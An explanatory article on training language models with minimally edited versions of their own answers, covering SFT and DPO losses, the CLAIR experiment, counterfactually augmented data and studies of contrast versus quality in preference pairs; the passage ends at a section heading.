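# Training language models on expert-edited versions of their own responses

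## What is an expert-edited response, and how does it become training data?

Training on expert-edited responses is a way to improve a language model using corrected versions of its own answers. The model answers a prompt, and an expert (a person or a stronger model) changes as little as possible to remove the errors. Developers then train the model on the edited answer, either alone or paired with the original. This is part of post-training, which turns a model that can only continue text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Most post-training data comes from people writing answers from scratch, stronger models supplying answers, or judges comparing several answers and picking one. An expert edit instead adds outside knowledge while keeping most of the model's own wording.

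Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened and what it connects. A model answers: "The Suez Canal opened in 1859. It connects the Mediterranean Sea to the Red Sea, so ships can sail between Europe and Asia without going round Africa." Digging began in 1859, but the canal opened in 1869. An editor who knows this changes the 5 to a 6 and leaves the rest alone. The model's answer is the *original response*, and the corrected version is the *edited response*. An edit like this one, which changes only what is wrong, is a *minimal edit*. The usual measure of an edit's size is *edit distance*, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, which in this case is one character substitution.

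In this field, an *editor* can be a paid annotator, a user who fixes a draft before sending it, a stronger model, a script that enforces a simple rule such as "no commas", or the model itself when instructed to look for its own mistakes.

### Other ways to get a better answer

The table shows what other sources might offer for the same question. The answers are invented.

| Source of the better answer | Example | What differs from the original |
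|---|---|---|
| Minimal edit | "The Suez Canal opened in 1869. It connects the Mediterranean Sea to the Red Sea, so ships can sail…" | The year |
| Judge choosing between two samples | "The canal opened in 1869 and joins the Mediterranean to the Persian Gulf." | The year, the wording, and a new error |
| Stronger model answering afresh | "Inaugurated on 17 November 1869 after a decade of construction, the Suez Canal links Port Said on the Mediterranean with Suez on the Red Sea." | The year, the tone, the choice of details |
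| Person writing a demonstration | "1869. Mediterranean to Red Sea." | The year, the length, the style |
| Full rewrite of the original | "Since 1869 ships have used the Suez Canal to pass between the Mediterranean and the Red Sea, which spares them the voyage round Africa." | The year and nearly every phrase |

A judge can only choose among the answers it is given, and here one has the wrong year and the other has the wrong sea. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, object to pairs that a model generates for itself because, when both responses contain the same false statement, the chosen one still contains it. They also criticise a method that reverses the editing process by inserting errors into a correct answer to create the worse response in a pair. The model was never likely to make those errors, so training against them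 does little to correct the mistakes it actually makes.

A stronger model can get every fact right, but its answer will also have its own tone and level of detail. This matters for judging edits too, because the editor is often a stronger model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested such edits and included fresh answers from a stronger model as a control, to separate the benefit of a narrow difference between original and edit from the benefit of a better writer.

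The standard recipe for chat models began with training on human demonstrations. OpenAI set out that recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts its first stage at about 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. A model trained on demonstrations learns the writer's habits along with the facts. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, argue that training on complete worked solutions teaches the model to copy many incidental choices, and that this does the most damage when the training set is small. They consider a full rewrite of the model's own text only a partial remedy, because it starts closer to the model's own output but still uses one complete version as the target.

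### Probability and supervised fine-tuning

A language model produces text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers call the model in training a *policy*, meaning a probability distribution π over responses *y* to a prompt *x*. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

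$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position *t* and $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it. Long products of small numbers are awkward, so everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. A difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.72 in probability.

Suppose that after "The Suez Canal opened in" the policy gives "1859" a probability of 0.6 and "1869" a probability of 0.2 (treating a year as one token). The log-probabilities are −0.51 and −1.61, so correcting the year lowers that token's log-probability by 1.10 nats. The tokens before the year are the same in both versions, and those after it should be about as probable as they were, so the edited response is roughly a third as likely as the original. The stronger model's sentence also has about thirty tokens.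 If their log-probabilities were on average half a nat lower than those of the policy's own tokens, the sentence's total log-probability would be 15 nats lower, making it about three million times less likely than the policy's own sentence.

Text is *on-policy* if the model would produce it with reasonable probability, and *off-policy* if the model would hardly ever produce it. Yang, Luo and colleagues count a response as on-policy when the initial model gives it a probability above a small threshold ε. This definition is looser than the one used in reinforcement learning, where on-policy data must come from the current policy. A fixed threshold is also hard to apply to long texts, because even a response the policy has just sampled has a tiny probability when it is hundreds of tokens long.

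*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is the simplest way to train on a given text. It adjusts the model's parameters θ to raise the probability of the target, by lowering the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, divide this sum by the length of the response and point out that every token then carries the same weight. In the edited Suez answer, the correction therefore gets one-thirtieth of the weight, and the rest goes to the twenty-nine tokens the model had already chosen. The loss also has no term that penalizes the mistake, so "1859" becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all the candidates at that position must add up to one.

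### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A *preference pair* consists of two responses to one prompt, one marked as better. If a judge picked the better of two samples, the pair is a *judge-selected pair*. When an expert edits a response, the edited version is the winner $y_w$ and the original is the loser $y_l$, so the pair includes the mistake as well as the correction.

To learn from pairs one needs an assumption about where preferences come from. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response has a hidden score, its reward *r*(*x*, *y*), and the chance that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ depends on the difference between their scores:

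$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be preferred. If one reward is higher by 2, that response has an 88% chance of being preferred. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so a pair doesn't show whether either response is good in absolute terms.

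Chasing reward without limit would ruin the model, because the estimated reward is accurate only for text like the text people have compared. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model that usually dates from before preference training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

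The expectation 𝔼 averages over prompts from the dataset 𝒟 and responses from the policy. The *KL divergence* is the average of log π(*y*|*x*) − log π_ref(*y*|*x*) over responses from π. It measures, in nats, how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and it is zero when the two models agree exactly. β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat, so a large β keeps the policy close to the reference model.

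This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy π* multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with its reward, and *Z*(*x*) rescales the results so that they add up to one. The formula shows how much extra reward a less likely response needs to become as likely as another. Suppose β is 0.1, a common setting, and the reference model is the policy from the Suez example. The edited answer's log-probability is 1.10 nats below the original's, so its reward must be only 0.11 higher for the two to become equally likely. The stronger model's sentence is 15 nats below the original, so its reward must be 1.5 higher. A response with zero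 probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

Earlier methods trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning to raise its score. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the reward. Let $\Delta(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the number of nats by which a policy π lifts a response above its level under the reference model, and write Δ* when that policy is the best one, π*. The reward is then

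$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\Delta^*(y) + \log Z(x)\big)$$

They put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. *Z*(*x*) is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. With the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown optimum, maximum likelihood yields the loss for *direct preference optimization* (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

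𝒟 is the set of preference pairs. $\Delta_\theta(y_w)$ is the change in the winner's log-probability since training began, and $\Delta_\theta(y_l)$ is the same change for the loser. β scales the difference between them, and σ turns the result into a probability that the model ranks the pair correctly.

At the start both changes are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training raises the edited answer's log-probability by 1 nat and lowers the original's by 2, the gap is 3 nats and the loss at β = 0.1 drops to 0.55. The loss drops to the same value if the edited answer's log-probability falls by 1 nat and the original's falls by 4, because the DPO loss depends only on the gap. Lambert reports that both probabilities often fall in practice. A fall in the preferred answer's probability while the loss improves is called *likelihood displacement*.

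The gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the parameters, shows how this loss treats an edit:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The weight *w* starts at one half for every pair and shrinks as the model learns to rank that pair correctly. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the model could degenerate. Every token before the edit appears in both responses after the same text, so its contributions inside the brackets cancel exactly. For the Suez pair, the update comes from the year and the tokens after it, which still contribute because they follow a different year in each version.

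### Three uses for one edit

Developers can use the edited response as an SFT target in place of a demonstration and discard the original. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) did this with answers that a model had revised itself. This method takes little compute and needs no reference model, but it loses the information that the original was wrong.

If the original response is kept, it and the edited version form a preference pair for DPO, with no need for a second sample or a judge. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLHF-V* that editing is also easier for annotators, because people struggle to rank two long answers with different faults, whereas correcting a false phrase is a clear task. Other losses can also use both texts. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (2023) aligns a machine summary with the user's corrected version token by token, then combines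 the ordinary likelihood loss with an "unlikelihood" loss, which lowers probability instead of raising it.

An edit can also be used as a correction at the point of error. Yakovleva and colleagues train on −log π(*y*\*|*s*), where *s* is the prompt plus the response up to the mistake and *y*\* is the replacement. In the Suez example, *s* ends at "opened in" and *y*\* is "1869". The model is not trained to imitate the rest of the answer. The replacements in their experiments average less than two tokens. A loss that applies only or mainly to the changed words is a *localised loss*. These uses can be combined, and *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses users' edits as preferences, supervision and a source of reward.

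The practice goes back to the spring of 2022. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) had a model refine its first output using written feedback, then fine-tuned on the refinement that best followed the feedback. Only large models could refine text this way. When asked to remove offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time, and a version with about 350 million parameters succeeded 1% of the time. That December, *Constitutional AI* replaced feedback on each answer with a short list of written principles, which the model used to criticise and revise its own text. In 2023, people did the editing, correcting machine summaries and, for *RLHF-V*, false statements in descriptions of images. In 2024, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo revise a smaller model's answers to make preference pairs, while Meta used human revisions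 in developing Llama 3.1. Work in 2026 has shifted to editing reasoning, the long working-out that a model produces before it answers. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a model replace the first wrong step in its own failed solutions to mathematics problems. The study by Yakovleva and colleagues followed in November.

### Two questions about any edit

All this work raises the question of what a model learns from the difference between the original and the edit. Yu and colleagues split the difference between a better and a worse response into the quality people want, shallow features that happen to accompany it, and random variation in wording. The stronger model's Suez answer mixes all three. It has the right year, but also an exact date and a more formal tone, and nothing in the pair marks the year as the reason for the preference. The edited answer differs from the original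 only in the year, but even this doesn't settle what the model should carry over to other prompts. It might learn a fact about one canal, a habit of distinguishing the start of construction from the opening, or just a tendency to give later dates.

Edited responses also differ in how likely the model was to produce them, and small edits have an advantage here. Yang, Bai and colleagues measured how probable various training texts were under the model they meant to train. Its own single-step corrections were the most probable, followed by its full rewrites, a stronger model's output, and reference solutions. But a short edit can still be improbable. If the model hasn't learned that the canal opened in 1869, that one token may lower the response's log-probability by ten nats.

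Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Yang, Luo and colleagues argue that DPO can never teach a response whose probability under the reference model is close to zero. Lambert describes a shift in practice that is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of that claim. In late 2024, the team behind the open model Tülu 3 found that preference data should include responses from the model being trained. A year later, the teams behind two other open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, took every preferred response from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and every rejected response from one with 0.6 billion, on the theory that the contrast between the two responses matters more than which model wrote them.

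## What does a model learn from two answers that differ only by an edit?

The recipe behind Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 relies on the contrast between two responses to the same prompt. Whether the responses come from two models or one, they differ in length, tone, layout and choice of facts as well as in correctness. A preference label marks which response is better but not why, and DPO lowers its loss through any difference that reliably separates winners from losers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe this as a problem of credit assignment.

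### How training picks up the wrong difference

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) showed that DPO can greatly exaggerate a single difference between paired answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After DPO trained it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Fine-tuning on the three-heading answers alone lowered the average to 4.4, and DPO on pairs with three headings in both answers left it at 6.1. The model had therefore learned from the three-versus-two pairs to write more headings rather than to write three.

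Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived a formula that helps to explain the overshoot. If winners and losers are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10. A response that is 1.5 times as common among winners as among losers gains a factor of about 58, and even a ratio of 1.2 gives a factor of about 6. Real training stops well short of this minimum but moves in the same direction, so slight, consistent habits can grow into large ones.

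How useful a feature is as a shortcut depends on how unevenly it falls on winners and losers. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, put a number on it. Take a feature such as bullet points, guess that the response with bullet points is the winner, and toss a coin if both responses have them or neither does. The expected share of correct guesses is

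$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|p_w - p_l\big|$$

where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the shares of winners and losers with the feature. (The absolute value covers features that are commoner among losers, where the sensible guess is the opposite one.) If 90% of winners have bullet points and 40% of losers do, the guess is right 75% of the time.

Curci and colleagues prove this for responses sampled independently from two models, but the formula also holds without independence. Pairs in which both responses have the feature add equally to $p_w$ and $p_l$, so $p_w - p_l$ is the share of pairs where only the winner has it minus the share where only the loser does. For edited responses, that is how often the editor adds the feature minus how often the editor removes it. A feature the editor never adds or removes is useless as a shortcut. If the editor adds a feature to 30% of responses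 and removes it from 5%, picking the winner by that feature alone is right 62.5% of the time.

When the winner always comes from one model and the loser from another, the shortcuts can be very strong. Curci and colleagues tested several such pairings, including Qwen models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, the sizes that the Olmo 3 team used. The larger model's answer was longer in 81% of pairs, by a median of 524 characters. Answers from two OLMo 2 models showed no such length bias, but on school mathematics problems, a simple classifier that saw only formatting, such as bold text and hash marks, still ranked a random winner above a random loser 83% of the time, and 100% of the time for another pairing.

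Training on these fixed pairings made models better at telling the better answer in a pair from the worse one, but not at the tasks themselves. The share of pairs they ranked correctly was about 27% higher than with judge-selected pairs from many models. But the fixed pairings lowered the average score of one small OLMo model by 0.14 points, while the judge-selected pairs raised it by 4.80.

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, studied what models learn from ordinary preference pairs. They had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between the winner and the loser in each pair, then do the same for a model's answers before and after training. The two sets of differences had similar distributions, both for relevant traits such as helpfulness and for irrelevant ones such as tone and writing style. Of the differences that Llama-2-7B-Chat learned, 19% were desirable when the winner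 always came from the same model, compared with 30% when a reward model chose between Llama's own samples.

### What an edit cancels and what it leaves

An edit keeps the rest of the text fixed, so the two answers differ only where the editor changed something. *Di3PO* (2026) does the same for image generators by keeping most of the picture the same, so that the two versions differ only in the part that needs improving, such as lettering. With text, even the words an editor leaves alone can affect training, depending on where the edit falls.

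Write $\delta_t(y)$ for the change in the log-probability of token *t* since training began, so that $\Delta_\theta(y)$, the change for the whole response, is the sum of the $\delta_t(y)$. If the two versions first differ at position *k*, the gap that DPO widens has three parts:

$$\Delta_\theta(y_w)-\Delta_\theta(y_l)=\underbrace{\sum_{t<k}\big[\delta_t(y_w)-\delta_t(y_l)\big]}_{=\,0}+\underbrace{\delta_k(y_w)-\delta_k(y_l)}_{\text{first changed token}}+\underbrace{\sum_{t>k}\delta_t(y_w)-\sum_{t>k}\delta_t(y_l)}_{\text{everything after it}}$$

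The first part is zero because the opening is identical in both versions. The third part usually isn't zero, even where the later words match, because those words follow different text in each version.

Suppose the model answers the Suez question with "It opened in 1859, ten years after digging began", and the editor again changes the year to 1869. The table shows made-up probabilities before and after some training.

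| Text | In the edited answer | In the original | Contribution to the gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It opened in" | 0.30 → 0.33 | 0.30 → 0.33 | 0.10 − 0.10 = 0 |
| "1869" or "1859" | 0.20 → 0.40 | 0.60 → 0.40 | 0.69 + 0.41 = 1.10 |
| "," | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0 |
| "ten" | 0.30 → 0.36 | 0.05 → 0.03 | 0.18 + 0.51 = 0.69 |
| "years after digging began" | 0.40 → 0.40 | 0.40 → 0.40 | 0 |

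The gap is 1.79 nats, and at β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.61. More than a third of the gap comes from "ten", which the editor didn't change. Training made "ten" more likely after 1869 and less likely after 1859, which is useful here because the digging did take ten years. The opening words also became more probable, but by the same amount in both versions, so they don't affect the loss. An equal drop in both versions wouldn't have affected it either.

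In a real model the other rows after the year wouldn't be exactly zero. The two contexts differ by one digit, so the model's internal state is nearly the same in both, and the training updates on each later word mostly cancel. The remainders can still add up: if 300 later tokens contribute 0.005 nats each, they contribute 1.5 nats together, which is more than the year contributes. The earlier the edit, the more tokens follow it and can add to this total, up to almost the whole response when the edit is in the opening line. Two independent samples usually diverge within a few words, and after that they have no matching tokens whose updates could cancel.

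A common variant of DPO, which Curci and colleagues use, divides each response's log-probability by its length. If an edit changes the length, the opening that both versions share no longer cancels exactly. Each of its tokens enters the gap with a weight of $1/|y_w| - 1/|y_l|$, which is negative when the edited response is longer, so training pushes down the probability of the shared opening. For an edited response of 250 tokens and an original of 200, the weight is only −0.001 per token, against 0.004 for a changed token in the edited response, but it applies to every token before the edit.

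This algebra doesn't show what the model will do on other prompts. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, took a single training step on a single pair. The winner became more probable and the loser less so, while the probabilities of unrelated responses barely changed. But a response similar in meaning to the winner also became noticeably more probable. So training on an edit also affects other responses that the model has already learned to treat as similar.

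### The CLAIR experiment

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested whether pairs of answers make better training data when the two answers differ less. Their method, Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), samples a response from the model being trained, here Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and has GPT-4 Turbo revise it. They prompted GPT-4 Turbo to act as a teacher who minimally improves a student's answer, making it clearer, more correct and more engaging while copying every part that needs no correction. They discarded revisions that changed the length too much, because these mostly came from GPT-4 Turbo misunderstanding the prompt.

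They built three other datasets for comparison, starting from the same 32,000 prompts:

- **On-policy judge pairs:** Llama answers twice and GPT-4 Turbo picks the better answer.
- **Off-policy judge pairs:** both answers come from other models, with existing judgements. About 80% of the winners came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
- **Stronger model preferred:** GPT-4 Turbo answers the prompt afresh, and its answer always beats Llama's.

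After filtering, each dataset had between 29,000 and 32,000 pairs. The researchers trained Llama on each dataset in separate runs, using SFT on the winners, DPO, and three other preference losses. Two of those three were anchored losses, one pushing the winner's probability up and the other pushing it down. Each run made 18 passes through the data, and the researchers tested the model after every pass. The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of hard questions with known answers. Llama scored 41.45% on it before training, and GPT-4 Turbo scored about 17 points higher.

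For each dataset, the table shows how similar the two responses in a pair were and the gain in points from the loss that worked best. Word overlap is the Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct tokens found in both responses divided by the number found in either. The AlpacaEval column gives the rise in length-adjusted win rate, as judged by another model.

| Dataset | Word overlap | Edit distance (characters) | Best loss | MixEval-Hard, June 2024 | MixEval-Hard, August 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
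|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43.1% | 1,108 | Anchored, up | 7.65 | 5.95 | 5.08 |
| On-policy judge | 39.1% | 1,258 | Anchored, up | 4.65 | 5.35 | 5.51 |
| Off-policy judge | 18.1% | 1,203 | Anchored, down | 2.70 | 4.80 | 2.40 |
| Stronger model preferred | 24.4% | 1,607 | SFT | 2.45 | 5.05 | 6.99 |

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2025, conclude that the narrow contrast in the revisions is a major driver of performance. Their best evidence is the comparison with GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answers, because both datasets use the same prompts, the same model to write the losers and the same model to write the winners. With the loss that worked best for CLAIR, the revisions raised the June score by 7.65 points and the fresh answers lowered it by 1.70. On the June questions, all four preference losses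 made the model worse when the winners were fresh answers, and only SFT, which ignores the loser, brought a gain. On the August questions, two of the four losses brought gains with fresh answers, of 2.25 and 1.65 points. But fresh answers are also less like anything Llama would have written, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of a narrower difference from the effect of more familiar text.

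CLAIR's lead over on-policy judge pairs is much less secure. The gains are the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen on the test itself. With 988 questions, each June score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so much of a three-point lead could be due to chance. The lead shrinks to 0.6 points on the August questions and reverses on AlpacaEval, where the on-policy pairs reach 7.63 with the other anchored loss. Picking the best checkpoint doesn't explain the whole lead, since the average June gain across all 18 is 2.93 points for CLAIR and at most 1.60 for on-policy pairs. But the lead does depend on the loss, as CLAIR's best June gain with plain DPO was 0.55 points, against 4.00 for the on-policy pairs.

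This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contrast, because GPT-4 Turbo's revisions can add facts that Llama hasn't learned, whereas a judge can only choose between two answers that Llama wrote. The revisions were also large. They differed from the originals by about 1,100 characters on average, perhaps 180 words, and two separate samples from Llama differed by only 14% more. Edit distance is also an imperfect measure of similarity, because it grows with the length of the answers. For example, the off-policy pairs have a lower edit distance than the on-policy pairs but less than half the word overlap.

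An editor told to make an answer more engaging, with room to change 1,100 characters, will leave traces of its own style. In D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' example, GPT-4 Turbo corrects a count of Parisian restaurants in the second line, so the terms for the two answers cancel exactly only up to that point. Greater length seems to be one of the traits Llama picked up. Its answers grew by an average of 966 characters after DPO on CLAIR pairs, compared with 341 after DPO on on-policy pairs.

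The breakdown by question type raises a further doubt about what the model learned. More than half of CLAIR's gain in June came from trivia questions, where accuracy rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. The edits probably changed how Llama answers, for instance how fully, and so how often its answers contain the expected name. They are unlikely to have taught it much trivia, since they were made to answers on unrelated prompts.

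### Minimal edits for classifiers

Teaching by minimal edits is older than DPO. The word "horror" appears more often in negative film reviews, so a classifier learns to treat it as evidence of a negative review, although plenty of people like horror films. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite positive reviews as negative and negative reviews as positive, without unnecessary changes. Researchers call the result *counterfactually augmented data*. The editors had no reason to change "horror", so it appeared once under each label and stopped predicting either, the same kind of cancellation as in DPO.

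A simple linear classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews got 80% of original reviews right but only 51% of edited ones, no better than guessing. When trained on originals and edits together, it got 84% of the originals and 87% of the edited reviews right. When trained on the same number of reviews but with no edits among them, it got only 54% of the edited ones right. The benefit usually carried over to other kinds of text. BERT, an early pretrained language model, improved from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews when edits replaced half of its training data.

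The study also found that editors leave traces in the text, and BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. Classifiers trained only on edited reviews did badly on originals, so the edits had introduced misleading patterns. This does little harm with film reviews, because the editors turned positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive, so their habits appeared under both labels. In preference pairs the edited response is always the preferred one, so any trace of the editor predicts the label. A preference dataset with only one editor therefore has much the same weakness as one that always takes its preferred responses from the same model.

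There is usually more than one possible minimal edit. When Kaushik and colleagues gave the same review to two workers, the positions the workers changed overlapped by 42% in the shortest reviews and by only 16% in the longest. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) attributes one failure of training on edited text to this freedom in what editors change. If several features of a text bear on the label and editors change only the most obvious one, the classifier learns too little about the others. Similarly, an editor of preference data might always correct dates but never add missing caveats. The preferred and rejected answers would then lack the same caveats, and the model would learn nothing about them.

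*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that annotators told to rewrite a sentence without negation may just find another shortcut. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) suggest a way to check whether a set of marked words determines the label in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. If it does, adding noise to those words should hurt accuracy everywhere, while adding noise to the rest should, relatively speaking, help on new kinds of text.

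Two recent studies offer ways to reduce the influence of an editor's style. When Curci and colleagues drew their responses from nine models instead of two, still without a judge, the average gain rose for three of the four models they trained (for Gemma-2-2B, from 0.82 to 2.00 points). This suggests that using several editors might help, although they didn't test edits. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) adds pairs that have the same facts in different styles and labels the answer in the preferred style as the worse one. If a third of all pairs differ in fact, each style-only pair gets half the weight of a factual pair, so the average push towards the style is zero when training begins. This removes only the average, so some of the bias remains if style and correctness vary together from pair to pair.

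The same reasoning applies to reward models, which learn to score responses from such pairs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest that irrelevant differences make a reward model a less accurate stand-in for real preferences, but they did not train any reward models to check this. In principle, edits could suit reward models even better than they suit DPO. The simplest kind of reward model adds up a weight for each word, so its gradient is proportional to the winner's word counts minus the loser's. Every unchanged word cancels, whether it comes before or after the edit. In a neural reward model, which takes context into account, the cancellation is no longer exact.

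### Does the contrast matter, or the quality of the winner?

A good edit produces a better answer and creates a quality gap between that answer and the original. To decide where to spend their effort, developers need to know which of these helps more. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) describes a literature divided between people who make the quality gap as wide as possible and people who prefer fine distinctions.

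Geng and colleagues argue that a difference in quality between two responses is enough to improve a model, even when both responses are weak. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks, to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The larger Qwen model is no better than Tülu overall, yet Tülu's average rose to 63.4. Training on the official Tülu 3 preference data, in which GPT-4o chose the preferred answers from the output of much stronger models, gave 63.0. In a separate test with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO on pairs from weaker models raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5, while SFT on the preferred answers alone lowered it to 56.1.

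They then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the quality gap between the paired answers grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. Improving the preferred answers also helped only until they were about as good as Tülu's own.

Pan and colleagues started from the same Tülu model and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The AlpacaEval score rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points when they improved the preferred answers and kept the gap between preferred and rejected answers constant, but by 0.8 to 1.4 points when they made the rejected answers worse and kept the preferred ones constant.

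The two sets of results conflict less than the conclusions do. Pan and colleagues' gaps may all have been past the point where Geng and colleagues saw gains level off, which would explain why widening them further did little. This is only a guess, because the studies score quality on different scales. The choice of test matters too. The same improvement in winners raised scores by 8.7 points on AlpacaEval but only 0.7 on school mathematics. AlpacaEval uses a model to judge whole answers, and style affects its judgments. It seems that a pair needs some minimum gap, and that beyond it better winners help most where style matters.

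A gap between the two answers doesn't always help. Geng and colleagues found that training Tülu on pairs of answers from the largest Qwen model and the next two sizes down made it worse. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that pairs favoring a 7-billion-parameter search model over a 3-billion-parameter one from the same family lowered a stronger model's score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points.

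The results in *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) make it harder to treat any of these gains as proof that a model learned the intended difference. Lee and colleagues trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on pairs of solutions to mathematics problems in all four combinations of right and wrong. Every combination raised the model's score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the preferred solution was wrong and the rejected one right. The final answer evidently mattered less than other qualities of the reasoning. Training on the 5,000 pairs whose solutions differed most in how well each step followed from the last worked as well as training on all 16,500.

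Reversing the labels is a useful check because it shows how much of a gain comes from DPO training in general. Geng and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training the model to prefer its own answers over a smaller model's raised its average score by 0.4 points, and training with the labels reversed lowered it by 0.7. The CLAIR comparison did not include this check.

These studies measure the gap in quality between two answers, not how much of the text differs. Correcting one digit in the Suez answer improves its quality a lot but barely changes the text. Huang and Goyal combine both measures in a single score. They squash the difference in reward between two responses to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, then divide it by the sum of the responses' edit distance and the difference in their log-probabilities. Across their datasets, this score had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement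 on AlpacaEval, stronger than that of the reward difference alone (0.43) or edit distance alone (−0.51).

Huang and Goyal also used the score to choose pairs from a pool of Llama-2-7B-Chat's own samples. Training on these pairs raised the model's win rate from 12.6% to 22.4%. When they dropped the reward difference and chose pairs only for being close together, the win rate reached just 14.8%. The two answers in such a pair differ very little, and most of that difference is not an improvement.

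## How far is an edited answer from what the model would have written?

Even a one-digit edit can produce an answer the model is very unlikely to write, if the correction is a fact it never learned. Yang, Luo and colleagues argue that how unlikely the model is to write the edited answer determines whether it can learn from the edit through DPO at all. They trained LLaVA-1.5, a family of models that answer questions about images, on responses that GPT-4V had corrected under instructions to change as little as possible.

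Yang, Luo and colleagues argue that an edited response may contain wording the model would hardly ever choose, so its probability under the reference model falls below the small threshold ε and it counts as off-policy. The KL penalty then keeps the policy from learning to produce it, because the KL divergence approaches infinity if the policy gives a response positive probability while the reference model's probability for it approaches zero. DPO training also stalls, because the weight *w* on the pair nears zero while the edited response is still too unlikely for the model to produce. They conclude that developers should fine-tune on the edits before running DPO.

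### Measuring the distance

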